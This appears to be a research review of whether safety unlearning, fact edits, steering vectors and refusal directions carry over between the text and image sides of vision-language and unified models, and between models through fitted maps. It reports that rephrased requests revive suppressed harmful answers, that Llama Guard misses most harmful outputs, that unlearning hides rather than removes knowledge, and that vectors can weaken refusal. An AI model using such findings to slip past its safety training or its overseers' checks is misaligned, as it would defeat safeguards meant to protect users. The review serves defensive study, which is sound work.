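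The test was favourable to text unlearning because the images contained harmful requests in writing. Li and colleagues had found that models refuse harmful text in an image much more readily than purely visual harm. It is unclear from this result whether text unlearning would work as well for a photograph without words.

Transfer from images to text was weaker, but how much weaker depends on the measure. After image training, LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 40% of the written requests, IDEFICS 32% and InstructBLIP 3%. However, a model could reasonably answer some of those requests, such as one about the materials used for demolition in mining. Measured with Llama Guard, image training reduced harmful answers by 61% in LLaVA-1.5, 70% in IDEFICS and 82% in InstructBLIP, a much smaller difference between the models. There were only 72 written requests, and after training the models gave harmful answers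 to ten, seven and two of them, respectively.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model combines images and text. They say InstructBLIP's narrow channel ties the two modalities together, while LLaVA's projector lets the backbone process them separately. This is plausible, but the models also have different image encoders and training histories, so comparing three models can't isolate the cause.

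They also tried unlearning in one component at a time. Training only the image encoder or only the component that joins image and text (the projector, in LLaVA) had no effect on answers to written requests, while training the backbone did. In LLaVA, a request without a picture never passes through either of the first two components, so changes there can't affect the answer.

### Choosing where to unlearn

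Balaji and colleagues propose a remedy, CrossInf, which restricts unlearning to the parts of the backbone that matter most to both modalities. It divides the backbone into blocks, each a single component of one layer, and scores every block before training begins.

For each example, CrossInf summarises the gradient in a block by two numbers, which measure how strongly the loss responds to changes there. Let the rows of $F$ hold these numbers for the examples to forget, and the rows of $P$ hold them for a small set of examples in the other modality. With $n$ examples to forget and a small constant $\lambda$, the block's score is

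$$S=\sum_{i,j}\Bigl|\bigl(P\,C^{-1}F^\top\bigr)_{ij}\Bigr|,\qquad C=\tfrac1n F^\top F+\lambda I.$$

Suppose there is one example to forget and one from the other modality, each with a single value per block, and $\lambda$ is negligible. If the values in one block are 2 for the example to forget and 3 for the other example, the block's score is 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5. If a second block has values of 2 and 0.5, its score is 0.25. CrossInf would therefore rank the first block higher, because the other modality is more sensitive to change there. It then trains only the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of blocks, depending on the model.

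Scoring added less than 9% to the training time. It requires some examples from the other modality, but the model never trains on them.

With CrossInf, Llama Guard classified 1.4% of LLaVA-1.5's answers to written requests as harmful after image training, instead of 13.9%, and none of the other two models' answers. The share of requests that the models failed to refuse changed by only 3 or 4 percentage points, rising from 40% to 43% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 3% to 6% in InstructBLIP, and falling from 32% to 28% in IDEFICS. The two measures disagree partly because LLaVA-1.5 often repeated the question or a phrase such as "I don't know" over and over. Such answers are harmless, but they are more a sign of damage to the model than of a well-learned refusal.

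Llama Guard's scores near zero also understate how often the unlearned models give harmful answers. Three people labelled a sample of answers without knowing which model had written them, and by their labels the rate of harmful answers fell by 36 percentage points after unlearning. Llama Guard missed 74% of the answers from unlearned models that they considered harmful.

When Balaji and colleagues presented the same kinds of request differently, much of the behaviour that text unlearning had suppressed returned. CrossInf again reduced Llama Guard's count to zero, but at the settings used in the main tests, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP still failed to refuse more than 60% of these requests.

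### Facts follow a different pattern

For facts, forgetting transferred better when it was taught with images. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that two families of models recognised both by name and by picture. They wrote each question in a text form, such as "Where was Taylor Swift born?", and an image form, which shows her picture and asks "Where was this person born?" They used different pictures for training and testing.

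In tests of four unlearning methods on two Qwen3-VL models and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, training with pictures also suppressed answers to written questions, but training on text alone transferred poorly to questions with pictures. A developer who tested only with text could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had forgotten a fact that it would still reveal when given a photograph.

The contrast with harmful requests probably arises because refusal can depend on a general property of the request, whereas recalling a fact depends on a link between one subject and one answer. Unlearning from the written name may weaken recall when the model reads the name but not when it sees the face. Unlearning from the face may affect both if the model identifies the person before recalling the fact.

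How the model learned the fact also matters. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 the names of 100 invented people from either photographs or written descriptions. The model could then name some of them in the other modality, and did so more often when it had learned from photographs. Larger versions of Gemma 3 learned more names, but the proportion that carried over hardly changed.

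Wen and colleagues then retrained the models with different names for the same people. The models had trouble unlearning a name in a different modality from the one in which they had learned it. This is a problem for developers, who often can't tell whether a model learned a fact from text, pictures or both.

Steering may have a similar limit. *MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a steering direction built from contrasts in text alone is ineffective for unlearning in models that process images and text together.

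### Which format should the examples take?

A developer who has image-and-text examples of bad behaviour can replace each picture with a description before unlearning. *Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on a version of VLGuard, the safety dataset discussed earlier. The study counted how often LLaVA-1.5-7B refused or gave an irrelevant answer, which is good for unsafe requests and bad for safe ones.

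| Examples to forget | Unsafe requests (%) | Safe requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 image-and-text | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| 341 image-only | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 text-only | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| 500 image-and-text, 500 text-only | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| 500 image-and-text, 1,000 text-only | 97.5 | 35.1 |

With 1,000 examples in total, text examples suppressed unsafe answers best, image-and-text examples did worst, and an even mixture of the two fell in between. The much better result in the last row used 500 more examples, so the mixture may not explain all of the improvement.

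A second dataset, of harmful memes about COVID, gives better evidence for mixing formats. The aim was to make the model unable to rate chosen memes as not, somewhat or very harmful. After training on 250 examples in a single format, the model still rated 71 to 81% of these memes correctly. Training on 200 mixed examples (50 image-and-text and 150 text-only) reduced this to 23%, but also somewhat reduced accuracy on memes the model should still have rated correctly.

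Yao and colleagues built a method, ModRoute, that decides which examples to convert to text. For a picture with pixel values $v_1,\dots,v_m$ and unlearning loss $\ell$, it computes

$$G=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_k}\right|.$$

A high value means small changes to the picture would strongly affect the loss. ModRoute converts the examples with the highest values, on the theory that training on those pictures would disturb the model's visual abilities most. It recalculates the values during training and converts the same share of the harmless examples.

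When ModRoute converted half the VLGuard examples, the model refused or sidestepped 98% of unsafe requests, but also 31% of safe ones, up from 11% before unlearning. Converting a random three quarters did almost as well, at 96% and 31%, so the amount of text explains much of the benefit. ModRoute's advantage over random selection was clearer when both converted half. Yao and colleagues caution that their findings apply mainly to behaviour that words can describe, and that faces, artistic styles and fine visual details may need training on images.

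### Hidden knowledge

One mixture of 750 examples left the model correct on only 0.7% of the chosen memes. Random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so the model had probably learned to avoid the right answer, which doesn't show that it lost the knowledge behind it.

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, found similar signs with faces. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three celebrities while still recognising seven others. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model never named the three when asked who was in the picture, and it named the other seven 87% of the time. But when asked whether the picture showed a particular forgotten person, it correctly said yes 41% of the time. After simple gradient ascent, the model failed to identify the three celebrities in both tests, but only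 because it could no longer recognise anyone.

The best method, HFRU, trained only the image encoder. The model then failed to name the three celebrities in more than 99% of open questions and failed to confirm their identity in 96% of yes-or-no questions, but it still recognised the other seven almost every time. The image encoder can therefore be a good place to intervene for faces. However, HFRU leaves the backbone unchanged, so the model would still answer written questions about the same people, and HFRU alone would not satisfy a request to delete personal information.

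For several methods, Lin, Jia and colleagues could also restore forgotten identities with a little further training. They conclude that many methods hide knowledge more than they remove it. Forgetting that transfers between modalities should therefore not count as evidence that the knowledge was removed, because a model can learn to suppress an answer for both kinds of input.

### From written answers to generated pictures

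The tests so far changed the input but always examined written answers. Gao and colleagues instead tested whether edits to a model's facts carry over to the pictures it generates. Their benchmark, UniKE, contains 2,971 edits, 964 to visible attributes such as colour and 2,007 to relations such as a person's occupation. After each edit, the model generates a picture from a prompt that mentions the subject without revealing the old or new fact. A separate vision-language model then checks whether the picture shows the new fact.

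The study tested three editing methods on three unified models. The 92% success rate in text mentioned earlier was the best result for relations, and the best rate across all edits was 77.9%. The table gives results for one method, PMET, as percentages of edits. It includes a test in which the model wrote out the information it had about the subject before drawing the picture.

| Model | New fact in direct text test | Picture drawn directly | New fact in written reasoning | Picture drawn after reasoning |
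|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

Part of the gap between text and pictures also appears when models are tested only on text. The direct test gives the model the exact sentence used for the edit and checks only the next token. When the sentence instead placed the subject in a realistic scene, success on attributes fell by about 70%, and the models stated the new fact in only about half of their written reasoning. Such a fragile edit would be unlikely to change many pictures even if the model used all the same components for text and images.

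Some facts are also hard to draw or check. Occupations were the easiest relations because a picture can show a uniform or tool, but it rarely shows who created something.

The gap is real despite these problems, because even edits that appeared in the reasoning often failed to appear in the picture. To explain it, Gao and colleagues examined the signal that each model's language component sends to its image generator. In Ovis-U1, the edit changed this signal by only 8% of its size. A fixed projection then shrinks the signal from 4,096 numbers to 1,536 and keeps about 35% of the change's squared length, close to the 37.5% expected for a change in a random direction.

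This projection, which Gao and colleagues consider a bottleneck, can't be the main cause, because they measured the 8% change before the signal reached it. A larger change doesn't guarantee success either. In BLIP3o-4B, the edit changed the signal by 53% of its size, but fewer than a fifth of the pictures showed the new fact. The direction of the change must matter too, as they argue.

A small change in the model's signal can change a written answer. If "red" leads "blue" by 0.1 in the model's scores for the next word, a shift of 0.2 towards "blue" reverses the answer. But the image generator has to draw a blue apple from a signal that still mostly resembles the one for an ordinary apple, and it was trained on pictures in which apples are rarely blue.

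Writing the fact down first helps because the generator then receives it as an explicit description. This made the overall shift in the signal about nine times as large in Ovis-U1, five times in OmniGen2 and twice in BLIP3o-4B. The models' gains in pictures followed the same order. The same step would probably help less with unlearning, since a model that has only forgotten something has no new fact to write down.

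### Why inputs share changes more readily than outputs

Written and pictured requests enter a vision-language model by different routes, but both pass through the late layers of the backbone, which produce the next-word probabilities. Training that makes a harmful answer less likely at that point can work for either kind of request.

After text unlearning, LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 1% of pictured requests, down from 86%, although its activations for harmful pictures hardly changed (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change). In all three models that Balaji and colleagues tested, the largest weight changes were in the late layers. Unlearning seems to have changed what the model does with a harmful request more than how it represents the picture.

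The models in UniKE generate pictures using a diffusion transformer for the final steps, and it doesn't use the word probabilities that the edits were meant to change. Concept erasure avoids this problem because it trains or edits the generator to change the pictures it produces.

Training aimed at one kind of output, text or images, can still damage the other without transferring the intended change. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) trained unified models on a series of image-understanding tasks. Their understanding declined by only 5 to 10 percentage points, but the training could largely destroy their ability to draw particular subjects learned through personalisation. Ordinary image generation barely changed.

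The contrast between inputs and outputs may also be smaller than these studies suggest, because the strong results for inputs concern refusal, while UniKE concerns facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that unlearning facts from text transfers poorly even to questions with pictures. A fairer comparison would be to unlearn the same facts from text in one unified model, then test both its answers about pictures and the pictures it generates.

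## Do steering vectors carry over between writing text and generating images?

Steering vectors carry over between writing and image generation for many everyday concepts, at least in models that use the same weights for both. They transfer more reliably from text to images than from images to text. Nobody seems to have tested this with a refusal vector or a vector for harmful content.

Edits to a model's factual knowledge mostly fail to change the images it generates, but researchers can add a steering vector directly to the activations of image tokens. In most systems, one network generates text and another generates images, so a vector from the first may not mean anything in the second. Some unified multimodal models, however, use the same layers to produce both text and image tokens. Their text and image activations have the same number of dimensions and pass through the same weights,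 so the same vector can be added to either without conversion.

### Steering in both directions

Zeng and colleagues used three such models: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion), and Liquid (7 billion). UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language, so they mainly encode what a picture shows. Emu3.5 and Liquid use image tokens learned by reconstructing pixels.

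The experiment covered eight concepts: emotion (sad to happy), age, cleanness, chaos (peaceful to chaotic), size, depth (far to near), position (left to right) and colour (blue to red). For each concept, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of pictures. The sentences in a pair differed only in the last word, as in "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy", and the researchers took the activation at that word. They made each pair of pictures by having an image editor change one picture towards each end of the scale, and averaged the activations over all image tokens. The steering vector was the average difference in activations across the pairs, scaled to length one.

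They then added each vector to every token the model generated, in a few neighbouring early, middle or late layers. The neutral prompts were plain descriptions of a scene for pictures and, for text, instructions to describe a day in the city and mention a given subject, such as a parked car.

A judge model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared each steered output with the unsteered one and chose which showed more of the concept, or called a tie. Its correct choices, averaged over all the steering strengths tested, give a score from 0 to 1, the area under the curve or AUC. Recovery compares the transferred vector with the native one:

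$$\mathrm{Rec}_{\text{img}}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{text vector on images})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{image vector on images})},\qquad \mathrm{Rec}_{\text{txt}}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{image vector on text})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{text vector on text})}.$$

In one test on text, covering six concepts, image vectors scored 0.47 and text vectors 0.56, so recovery was 0.47/0.56, or 84%. In the same test, text vectors averaged with a random direction scored 0.50, slightly better than the image vectors, so 84% recovery is further from full transfer than it sounds.

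Recovery also doesn't compare vectors at equal strength. Zeng and colleagues set a separate range of strengths for each setting, extending it until the outputs began to break down. When Emu3.5 generated images, the range for text vectors was more than three times as wide as that for image vectors. A developer who swapped one vector for the other would have to retune the strength.

### Which concepts carried over

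In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered on average 84% of the native effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the native effect on text. The image average includes left–right, which failed to transfer, but the text average excludes it because even text vectors barely steered it in text. Without left–right, recovery on images rises to 95%, so the advantage of text vectors is larger than the original averages suggest.

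The table gives recovery for each concept at these layers, with the cosine similarity between the text vector and the image vector.

| Concept | Text vector on images (%) | Image vector on text (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 105 | 99 | 0.47 |
| Age | 129 | 74 | 0.31 |
| Cleanness | 94 | 92 | 0.20 |
| Chaos | 77 | 90 | 0.14 |
| Size | 73 | 18 | −0.02 |
| Depth | 85 | 96 | 0.03 |
| Left–right | 7 | – | −0.02 |
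| Colour | 100 | 47 | 0.60 |

Emotion also transferred well across all three models and all depths, with an average recovery of 95% in both directions. Recovery for size averaged 112% on images but only 32% on text, and the reason isn't obvious. The picture pairs for depth also varied how much of the frame the subject filled, and in UniAR the vectors from these pairs steered text almost as well as native ones.

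Left–right steering failed in almost every test, including most tests within a single modality. Adding the same vector to every image token may be a poor way to move an object across a picture. Unified models still appear to share something about spatial relations between understanding pictures and generating them. Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, report that training can exploit transfer between the two for spatial relations, counting, and reading and drawing text.

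The main comparison had no random vectors, but the left–right vectors partly serve the same purpose. They had the same length as the others, and the researchers raised their strength in the same way, yet the judge rarely detected the intended change. The judge was a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human reviewers. Its agreement with them on 320 pairs was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

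Steering degraded text more than images. At the strength where the effect on text peaked, fluency fell to about three quarters of its normal level, and it collapsed at higher strengths. Images kept about 90% of their coherence at a strength that produced over 90% of the maximum effect.

### Why some transferred vectors beat the native ones

At the middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors were 123% and 129% as effective at steering images as the models' own image vectors, probably because those image vectors were weak.

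Text vectors recovered 123% of the native score of 0.44 in Emu3.5, or about 0.54, and 84% of the native score of 0.83 in UniAR, or about 0.70. These estimates are rough because the averages cover slightly different concepts, but they suggest that text vectors steered pictures less in Emu3.5, even though its recovery was higher. Zeng and colleagues also compared each steered picture with two edited versions of the unsteered one, one for each end of the scale. The results support this conclusion, since the pictures moved furthest in UniAR and by only a few points in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

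Some of the image vectors were also unstable. The researchers split the pairs into random halves, computed a vector from each half, and compared the two. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.91, except for the image vectors for emotion and left–right in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where it was between 0.45 and 0.84. More or better pairs might therefore strengthen some of the native vectors and lower the ratios.

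In the opposite direction, image vectors recovered only 37 to 59% of the native effect on text at the early and middle layers of these two models, but 87% and 91% at the late layers. A small native effect may again have inflated the late-layer percentages, since recovery reached 159% for emotion and 181% for colour at Emu3.5's late layers.

### Formal pictures and low-resolution prose

Happiness and age appear in both text and images. Zeng and colleagues also tried concepts that belong mainly to one medium, using UniAR and inspecting the outputs by eye.

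The researchers built a formality vector from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Steering towards formal language removed all 49 contractions from a set of twenty messages. When they added the same vector to image tokens, people wore suits, shoes became dress shoes, laundry was neatly stacked and a menu became plain typeset text, although no prompt mentioned clothing or manners. Steering the other way made the scenes warmer and more cluttered.

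When applied to image generation, a steering vector from English sentences to their French translations gave houses mansard roofs and turned a parked car into a vintage one. It also filled signs and newspapers with made-up French-looking words and made people look more feminine, which had nothing to do with the sentence pairs. A similar vector for Chinese worked in text but mostly added lettering to pictures. The French result shows that reusing a text vector to control pictures can bring in unintended associations that a test on text would not reveal.

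Steering vectors made from images had some odd effects on text. The researchers made one by contrasting sharp images with the same images reduced to 48 by 48 pixels. When asked to describe a day in the city, including the view from a window, the unsteered model wrote about the hum of traffic and the scent of coffee. When steered towards low resolution, it described a blurry view and wrote that it wasn't sure what it was doing. This answer had 36 words, while the normal length was about 65. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, produced answers of 57 to 73 words, so the shortening was specific to this vector.

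The vector for camera height transferred much less. In images, it cleanly moved the viewpoint from overhead to near the ground, but in text it only slightly shifted next-word probabilities, without changing which word was most likely.

### Separate regions with partly matching directions

Steering vectors transfer between text and images even though the two modalities' representations are far apart in all three models. In UniAR's middle layers, the average representation of happy images was 53 times as far from that of happy sentences as from that of sad images. But the sad-to-happy vectors for text and images had a cosine similarity of 0.47, while the similarity of two random directions would typically be within 0.03 of zero.

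Text and images can lie far apart in a model's activation space even when their steering vectors are partly aligned. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the average sad sentence is at (0, 0) and the happy one at (2, 0), while the sad image is at (0, 100) and the happy image at (1, 102). The happy image is then about 46 times as far from the happy sentence as from the sad image. The sad-to-happy vectors are (2, 0) for text and (1, 2) for images, and their cosine is 0.45. The offset of 100 between the modalities doesn't affect these vectors because it cancels when we subtract one image from another.

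For the same reason, Zeng and colleagues could add their vectors without correcting for the modality gap. D'Incà and colleagues needed that correction because their method uses an activation's position to determine whether to steer. In the example, only 45% of a push along the text direction goes along the image direction, which may also explain why transferred vectors often need more strength on images.

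*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) found that text and image activations are more separated in models trained from scratch to generate both than in models that were adapted from a text model or can write only text. So the gap is not simply left over from attaching vision to a finished text model.

If matching directions explained transfer, concepts with a higher cosine should transfer better. Across all three models, seven concepts and three depths, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was a modest 0.38. The 63 points in that calculation come from only seven concepts, so they are weaker evidence than 63 independent points would be. For text vectors applied to images, the correlation was 0.76 in UniAR but slightly negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid. The unreliable ratios in those two models partly explain the negative values. When Zeng and colleagues replaced recovery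 with the text vector's own score, the correlations became 0.42 and 0.32, though neither was statistically clear.

UniAR's text and image vectors for depth were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.03, but each steered the other modality nearly as well as the native vector. Colour had the highest cosine, but its image vector recovered less than half of the native vector's effect on text. In Emu3.5, most cosines were close to zero, yet text vectors still steered the images. This may be because later layers respond in the same way to several different directions, as they seem to with refusal. A low cosine between two vectors is not good evidence that they won't transfer, so a developer can't replace the steering test with a comparison of directions.

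### Why BAGEL gave a less favourable result

Wang and Li (2026) found in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* that steering vectors transfer mainly from text to images. According to Zeng and colleagues, the study showed that text vectors steered images well but image vectors did not steer text well, and that transfer was also limited in autoregressive models. Wang and Li worked mostly with BAGEL, which is unified in a much weaker sense than UniAR.

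According to *OmniTaskonomy* (2026), BAGEL has two sets of weights, called experts. One processes text and the features of input images. The other processes the tokens of images that BAGEL generates, which it produces by flow matching instead of next-token prediction. The experts have separate projections and feed-forward layers and interact only through attention. BAGEL runs both experts to generate images but only the first to write text. Text vectors therefore come from weights used for both tasks, while vectors from the second expert come from weights used only for generating images. This difference alone could produce the one-way result.

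In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training BAGEL on one of its two tasks improves the other. They invented 56 objects with made-up names and taught BAGEL either to draw each one from its name or to name it from a picture, then tested it on the task it had not been taught. After BAGEL had learned only to name the objects, an image recogniser choosing among 24 objects matched its drawings to the right one in 36% of cases, compared with 4% before training and 65% after training on drawing. Learning to name the objects therefore produced about half the improvement that training on drawing did (a transfer rate of 0.54). The transfer rate from drawing to naming was 0.36, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically clear.

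The kind of knowledge that crossed over did differ. A model trained only to draw an object picked its name from a list of four 60% of the time, up from 25% before training. Without the list, it was no better at naming the object than before training. *Modal Aphasia* reports a similar failure in two other unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. After learning to draw invented people from their names, the models did barely better than chance on written questions about those people's hair or eyes. The training had changed only the language backbone, so even knowledge stored in shared weights may be available for drawing but not for writing.

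The depth of an intervention also matters. Qiu and colleagues got BAGEL to draw some of their invented objects without any training by editing the activations at the object's name. The edit worked at layer 7 of 28 and had no visible effect from layer 14 on. The effect was specific, since an edit of the same size that pointed to a different object made BAGEL draw that object instead. In a comparison of four models, such an edit worked only where the model read pictures through an encoder for meaning, not where it used codes for reconstructing pixels. That fits UniAR's strong results, and Zeng and colleagues also suspect the image encoder. But the comparison covered few models, which also differed in other ways, so the encoder's role remains a guess.

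The two steering studies also differed in method. Zeng and colleagues built their image vectors from edited pictures, while Wang and Li report using small differences in text inputs for both kinds of vector. Zeng and colleagues tested free writing, and Wang and Li tested short answers to questions. It is hard to say which test is stricter. Qiu and colleagues' results show that a list of options can make transfer look better than it is, but a judge comparing two passages can notice a slight change in tone that would not alter a short answer.

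The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Both found that vectors transfer more easily from text to images than from images to text. Outside the late layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, Zeng and colleagues too found that image vectors had a weak effect on text. UniAR is the main exception.

### Would a safety vector carry over?

Zeng and colleagues tested vectors only for everyday concepts. They expect an intervention that makes a model's text safer to transfer automatically to its images, but they did not test this. Their concept closest to safety is probably chaos, but a messy street is very different from a request for violent or sexual images.

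Zeng and colleagues' results may not carry over to safety controls, because their prompts left the concept open, while a safety vector would have to work against a prompt that asks for the harmful content outright. Their French vector suggests this would be difficult, since scenes that the prompt explicitly placed in East Asia stayed East Asian at every strength. Chrabąszcz and colleagues met the same problem when they steered image generators away from unsafe content. Steering only the image network suppressed little, because the text embeddings still dominated the result. Steering only the text encoder helped slightly but damaged the pictures, and steering both worked best. Zeng and colleagues added their vectors only to the image tokens and left the prompt alone, so a safety version of their method might need to change both.

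Refusal is a further problem because it has no obvious visual form. Nobody knows whether a refusal vector would produce a blank image, a stern-looking person, or something else. A vector for harmful content, running from a violent scene to a peaceful one, would be easier to define and score in both modalities.

The nearest existing safety test used training instead of vectors. In a case study, *Modal Aphasia* trained a unified model on text alone to refuse requests for an unsafe concept. The model could then refuse to draw the concept when asked for it by its common name, but still draw it when asked with an unrelated expression for the same thing. This is a failure of effect transfer, but it doesn't show how well a vector would work. A vector added to the image tokens acts on the picture however the request is worded, which might help with reworded requests.

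Benchmarks for a proper test already exist. *UniSAFE* (2026) evaluates the safety of unified models, and *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) finds that BAGEL's safety differs considerably between its text and image tasks. Researchers could compute a harm vector from sentences, add it to UniAR's image tokens on explicit requests, and compare it with a vector from pictures and with random vectors of the same length. They would also need to check harmless prompts for unrequested changes, such as those the French vector made to people's appearance.

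## Can a safety direction be moved into a different model?

Researchers can move a safety direction into a different model if they first translate it with a map fitted on harmless text. This works well between small and large models of the same family, and less reliably between families. Translated directions have also reduced unsafe output from four image generators and one video generator. But in those tests the direction acted on the generator's text encoder, which is itself a language model, so they don't show that a direction found in text would work inside the network that generates the image.

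### Why a copied vector fails

A vector can be copied directly only between models whose activations have the same length, and even then it can fail. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations are both 4,096 numbers long. The paper tested vectors for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Without a vector, Llama 2 gave corrigible answers a probability of 64%. Its own vector raised this to 91%, but the one copied from Llama 3.1 lowered it to 56%.

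These two models have much the same architecture, so a difference in architecture need not explain why LLaDA's refusal direction failed in Llama-3.

### Fitting a map and rescaling the vector

To translate a vector from model A to model B, researchers run the same harmless texts through both and fit a map between the two sets of activations:

$$h_B(x) \approx M\,h_A(x) + b.$$

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset $b$ cancels:

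$$(Mh_1+b)-(Mh_2+b)=M(h_1-h_2).$$

The translated vector is therefore $Mv$. The map is fitted without unsafe examples, so it can transfer a safety direction only if the differences between harmful and harmless texts also appear among the harmless texts.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, compared three kinds of map. Ridge regression subtracts the average activation in each model and then minimises

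$$\sum_i \lVert M\tilde h_A(x_i)-\tilde h_B(x_i)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert M\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the centred activation and $\lambda$ discourages large entries in $M$. An orthogonal map may only rotate and reflect, so it preserves lengths and angles as far as the two dimensions allow. The third map is a small neural network.

Each map may stretch or shrink the vector, so Poppi and colleagues reset its length. They take $\beta$, the median length of the centred harmless activations in B divided by the median length in A, and use

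$$v_B=\beta\,\lVert v_A\rVert\,\frac{Mv_A}{\lVert Mv_A\rVert}.$$

Suppose A has two coordinates and B has three. After centring, three harmless texts give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in A, and (0, 4, 0), (0, 0, 4) and (0, −4, −4) in B. The exact linear map turns $(a, b)$ into $(0, 4a, 4b)$, so a safety vector of (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 1.2, 1.6). An orthogonal map gives (0, 0.3, 0.4), which has the right direction but only a quarter of the length. The median length of the text vectors is 1 in A and 4 in B, so $\beta$ is 4. The original safety vector has length 0.5, so the orthogonal map's result is rescaled to length 4 × 0.5 = 2, which gives (0, 1.2, 1.6) again.

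In real models the maps also disagree about the direction. Rescaling still matters, because steering FLUX.1-schnell without it was weaker and less consistent.

### Small and large models of one family

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested maps between two models' activations by joining the models. In model stitching, a text runs through the early layers of one model, the map converts the resulting activations, and the later layers of the other model finish the computation. If the joined model still predicts text well, the map has preserved most of the information those later layers use.

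Stitching from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. Stitching from Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B increased the loss more, to 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. A small model's activations don't contain distinctions the model never learned, and a linear map from them reaches only part of the larger model's activation space.

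Chen and colleagues then translated vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another European language. On average these steered the other model successfully, but for some languages the translated vector worked about as well as that model's own vector, while for others it hardly worked at all. It tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

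Refusal seems to transfer well between the same two Gemma models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between them on ten million tokens of general text, or on a mixture that included chats. A vector translated in either direction weakened refusal about as much as the target model's own vector. The test used only 15 samples at each strength. Their formula also adds the offset $b$ to the translated vector, which the cancellation above does not justify.

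*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that, in most cases, vectors translated from one model to another in the same family, either Llama 3 or GPT-2, produce similar behaviour.

### Between families

Oozeer and colleagues (ICML 2025) transferred interventions between models, including changes to refusal and the removal of backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear map, fitted it on the same data as the steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps like the one above.

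Fitting the map between models on the steering data makes a successful transfer hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues did this in their main experiment, which moved vectors between Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. On two-option questions, Llama 2's own refusal vector raised the probability the model assigned to refusing from 74.2% to 88.7%. Vectors translated from Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 raised it to 88.6% and 88.5%.

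The fitting method alone may produce such close agreement, even if the two models have nothing in common. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, least squares can usually fit every text exactly. The resulting map then turns the average difference in one model into the average difference in the other, which is the native vector.

The fairer test used a map fitted on texts about a different concept. Qwen2's vector then raised Llama 2's probability of refusing to 81.8%, about half the gain from Llama 2's own vector, and Llama 3.1's vector raised it to 85.5%. Refusal vectors translated into Qwen2 had no positive effect, though Qwen2's own vector had added only two percentage points. A vector for harmful content lost more than a third of its effect in five of the six model pairings. Some of the effect therefore transfers, but much less than the main experiment suggests.

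These probabilities are also weak evidence of whether a model will refuse in a written answer. When another model scored free answers, even the native refusal vector did not increase refusal in any of the three models. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) raises a related problem with earlier work on transfer, which often relied on coarse measures such as whether an answer contains a refusal phrase.

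Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoided the circularity by fitting their maps on neutral text. They moved vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared steering with probing, which uses a direction to detect a concept. A probe needs the map in the opposite direction. If $N$ maps B's activations into A's, then

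$$w\cdot Nh_B=(N^\top w)\cdot h_B,$$

so the translated probe is $N^\top w$.

Translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the native probe's above-chance accuracy. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance. If safety directions behave like those for truthfulness and sentiment, moving a detector of harmful requests into a new model may be easier than moving a vector that makes the model refuse them.

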